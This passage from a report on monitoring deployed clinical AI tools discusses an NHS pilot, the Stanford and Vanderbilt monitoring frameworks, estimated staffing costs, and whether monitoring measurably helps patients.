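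The third monitor tracked how often clinicians accepted the tools' results. At each site, four readers judged 180 images each over ten sessions. Agreement at the first site started at 72% and did not increase. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. Readers there may have begun to rely on the tools too much, or they may have learned when the tools were right. The study had no reference standard to distinguish between these explanations. No single reader's change was large enough to cross the control limits.

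The pilot also lost data because the platform deleted its raw monitoring records after 30 days and the team collected the second site's records too late. As a result, the first two monitors have results from only one hospital. In live use, the same deletion would have destroyed the evidence needed to investigate an incident. A hospital that audits quarterly needs to keep every output for well over three months, preferably for as long as it uses the device.

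### Stanford, Vanderbilt and the US registry

Stanford and Vanderbilt have mainly described how their monitoring is designed. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It covers whether a system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Checking for benefit is unusual, and it is valuable because an accurate tool whose output nobody acts on would pass the other two checks. Each system's plan specifies the measures, the review dates, the person who must act and what that person should do.

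*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes how a multidisciplinary team designed VAMOS, Vanderbilt's monitoring platform, around what users said they needed. Its dashboard shows accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts, and the hospital sets limits for each. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that staff can investigate a problem, correct the model or pause it. Peter Embi, who leads the work, calls the platform "clearly at a 1.0 version". Vanderbilt has made it open source, and the health systems listed as collaborators include UCSF and Mass General Brigham. Embi hopes hospitals that use the same model can warn each other about problems. For example, a hospital with many Hispanic patients could notice a problem that others have too few such patients to see.

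An earlier Vanderbilt study examined two models in live use, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* explains that the researchers checked the models month by month, using the scores the hospital had stored at the time. Using stored scores matters because a score recalculated later may include laboratory results that had not arrived when the doctor saw the original. The readmission figures may still have missed patients who were readmitted to a different hospital.

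Awais and Rehman list the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry among the tools hospitals can use for monitoring, but give no results from it. The argument for comparing hospitals through a registry is strong, but it still needs evidence on how many local problems the registry has found and how many hospitals fixed them.

### What monitoring costs

Published accounts more often describe monitoring as expensive than give its cost. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement writes that most health systems lack the staff and funding to monitor comprehensively. It also reports that some organisations assign a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional to each model. Cook and colleagues do not give staff hours or the number of alerts, and Luis and colleagues leave costs and staffing to future studies.

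A rough estimate for the haemorrhage tool is still possible, and the table gives one for the example hospital in a normal year. The audit figure is the one given earlier, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Task | Estimated hours a year |
|---|---|
| Quarterly accuracy audits | 33 |
| Counts of flags, failures and delays, one hour a month | 12 |
| Owner's time for reports and meetings, two hours a month | 24 |
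| Two investigations, eight hours each | 16 |
| Testing and introducing one new version | 20 |
| Total | 105 |

This amounts to about three weeks of full-time work, shared among several people. A hospital with 17 such tools, the number Mayo monitors, would need roughly one full-time post. The first year takes longer because of the acceptance test. Rechecking all 2,000 scans at three minutes each would take 100 hours. Checking only the 110 or so on which the tool and the original report disagree would take under six hours, but would miss any haemorrhage that both overlooked.

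At a hospital with a tenth as many scans, the audit would take only about three hours, but the other tasks would take almost as long as before, so the total would still be around 75 hours. That is nearly four minutes of staff time per scan, compared with about half a minute at the larger hospital. Small hospitals therefore probably monitor less partly because of this higher workload per scan, and not only because they lack skill or interest. Sharing the other tasks across a group of hospitals would help them more than a faster audit method.

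Alarms also take staff time to check. At the rate in the NHS pilot, a hospital that takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month would have to look at about 87 unusual images a month. At one minute each, that is around 17 hours a year for a monitor that does not measure accuracy. The time might be better spent auditing more cases against a reference standard, unless staff use the flags to retake poor images while the patient is still there.

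### Does monitoring help patients?

Mayo's experience shows that monitoring can find faults and lead to repairs. Before 2024, the AI team often learned from radiologists that results were missing. The missing results delayed the radiologists' reports and could delay treatment. The team now finds many of these problems first. The benefit is plausible, but Mayo's paper doesn't count delayed reports before and after the change, and it has no data on patients' health. Luis and colleagues did not study how anyone responded to alarms.

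A trial would have to be enormous to show whether monitoring improves patients' health. Suppose that each year the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one hospital in ten, leaving ten more haemorrhages a month unflagged at each. Suppose also that the delay harms 2% of those patients, and that monitoring leads to a repair nine months sooner. Monitoring would then prevent 1.8 cases of harm at each affected hospital, or about nine a year across 50 hospitals. Those hospitals would treat 60,000 patients with a haemorrhage in that year, and many would do badly for other reasons, so no trial could detect a difference of nine cases among them.

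Monitoring has a small benefit in this calculation because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. The benefit would be larger for a device whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed, or for one that many hospitals use and that fails at all of them after an update.

A more practical study would measure the time from the start of a fault to its repair. Hospitals could start monitoring on randomly chosen dates, and researchers could compare repair times before and after each date. They would have to run the same retrospective audit at every hospital, because a hospital that doesn't monitor won't have recorded its faults. Research on this scale is feasible in the NHS. Luis and colleagues note that LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of AI for prioritising chest X-rays, covered more than 90,000 images. The trial tested how the AI affected patients' route through care and did not test monitoring.

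Such a study should also measure the harm monitoring does. A false alarm can lead a hospital to suspend a tool that works, and audits take radiologists away from other work. For a low-risk tool with a stable record, frequent audits could do patients more harm than good.

### Would the results hold at an ordinary hospital?

The published programmes come from unusually well-resourced hospitals. Mayo has its own high-performance computers, its own image viewer and a team that both builds and monitors the algorithms. Vanderbilt and Stanford are academic centres that employ informatics researchers. The people who run a programme usually write the paper about it, and they have little reason to report that nobody used their dashboard. Programmes that lapsed when a grant ended or an enthusiast left are probably missing from the literature.

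Because of this bias, published programmes probably make monitoring look easier to sustain than it is. They may also understate how many faults monitoring would find at other hospitals, since a hospital without a specialist team is less likely to have noticed its problems by other means.

A hospital with fewer resources could still have found much of what Mayo did. Mayo used a list of weekly run counts to discover that two algorithms had stopped running, and any hospital whose software keeps a log could produce such a list. Tracing the artery algorithm's failures to image size and slice thickness, however, required pooled records and someone who could analyse them. A small hospital would probably have needed the manufacturer or a shared regional team to do this.
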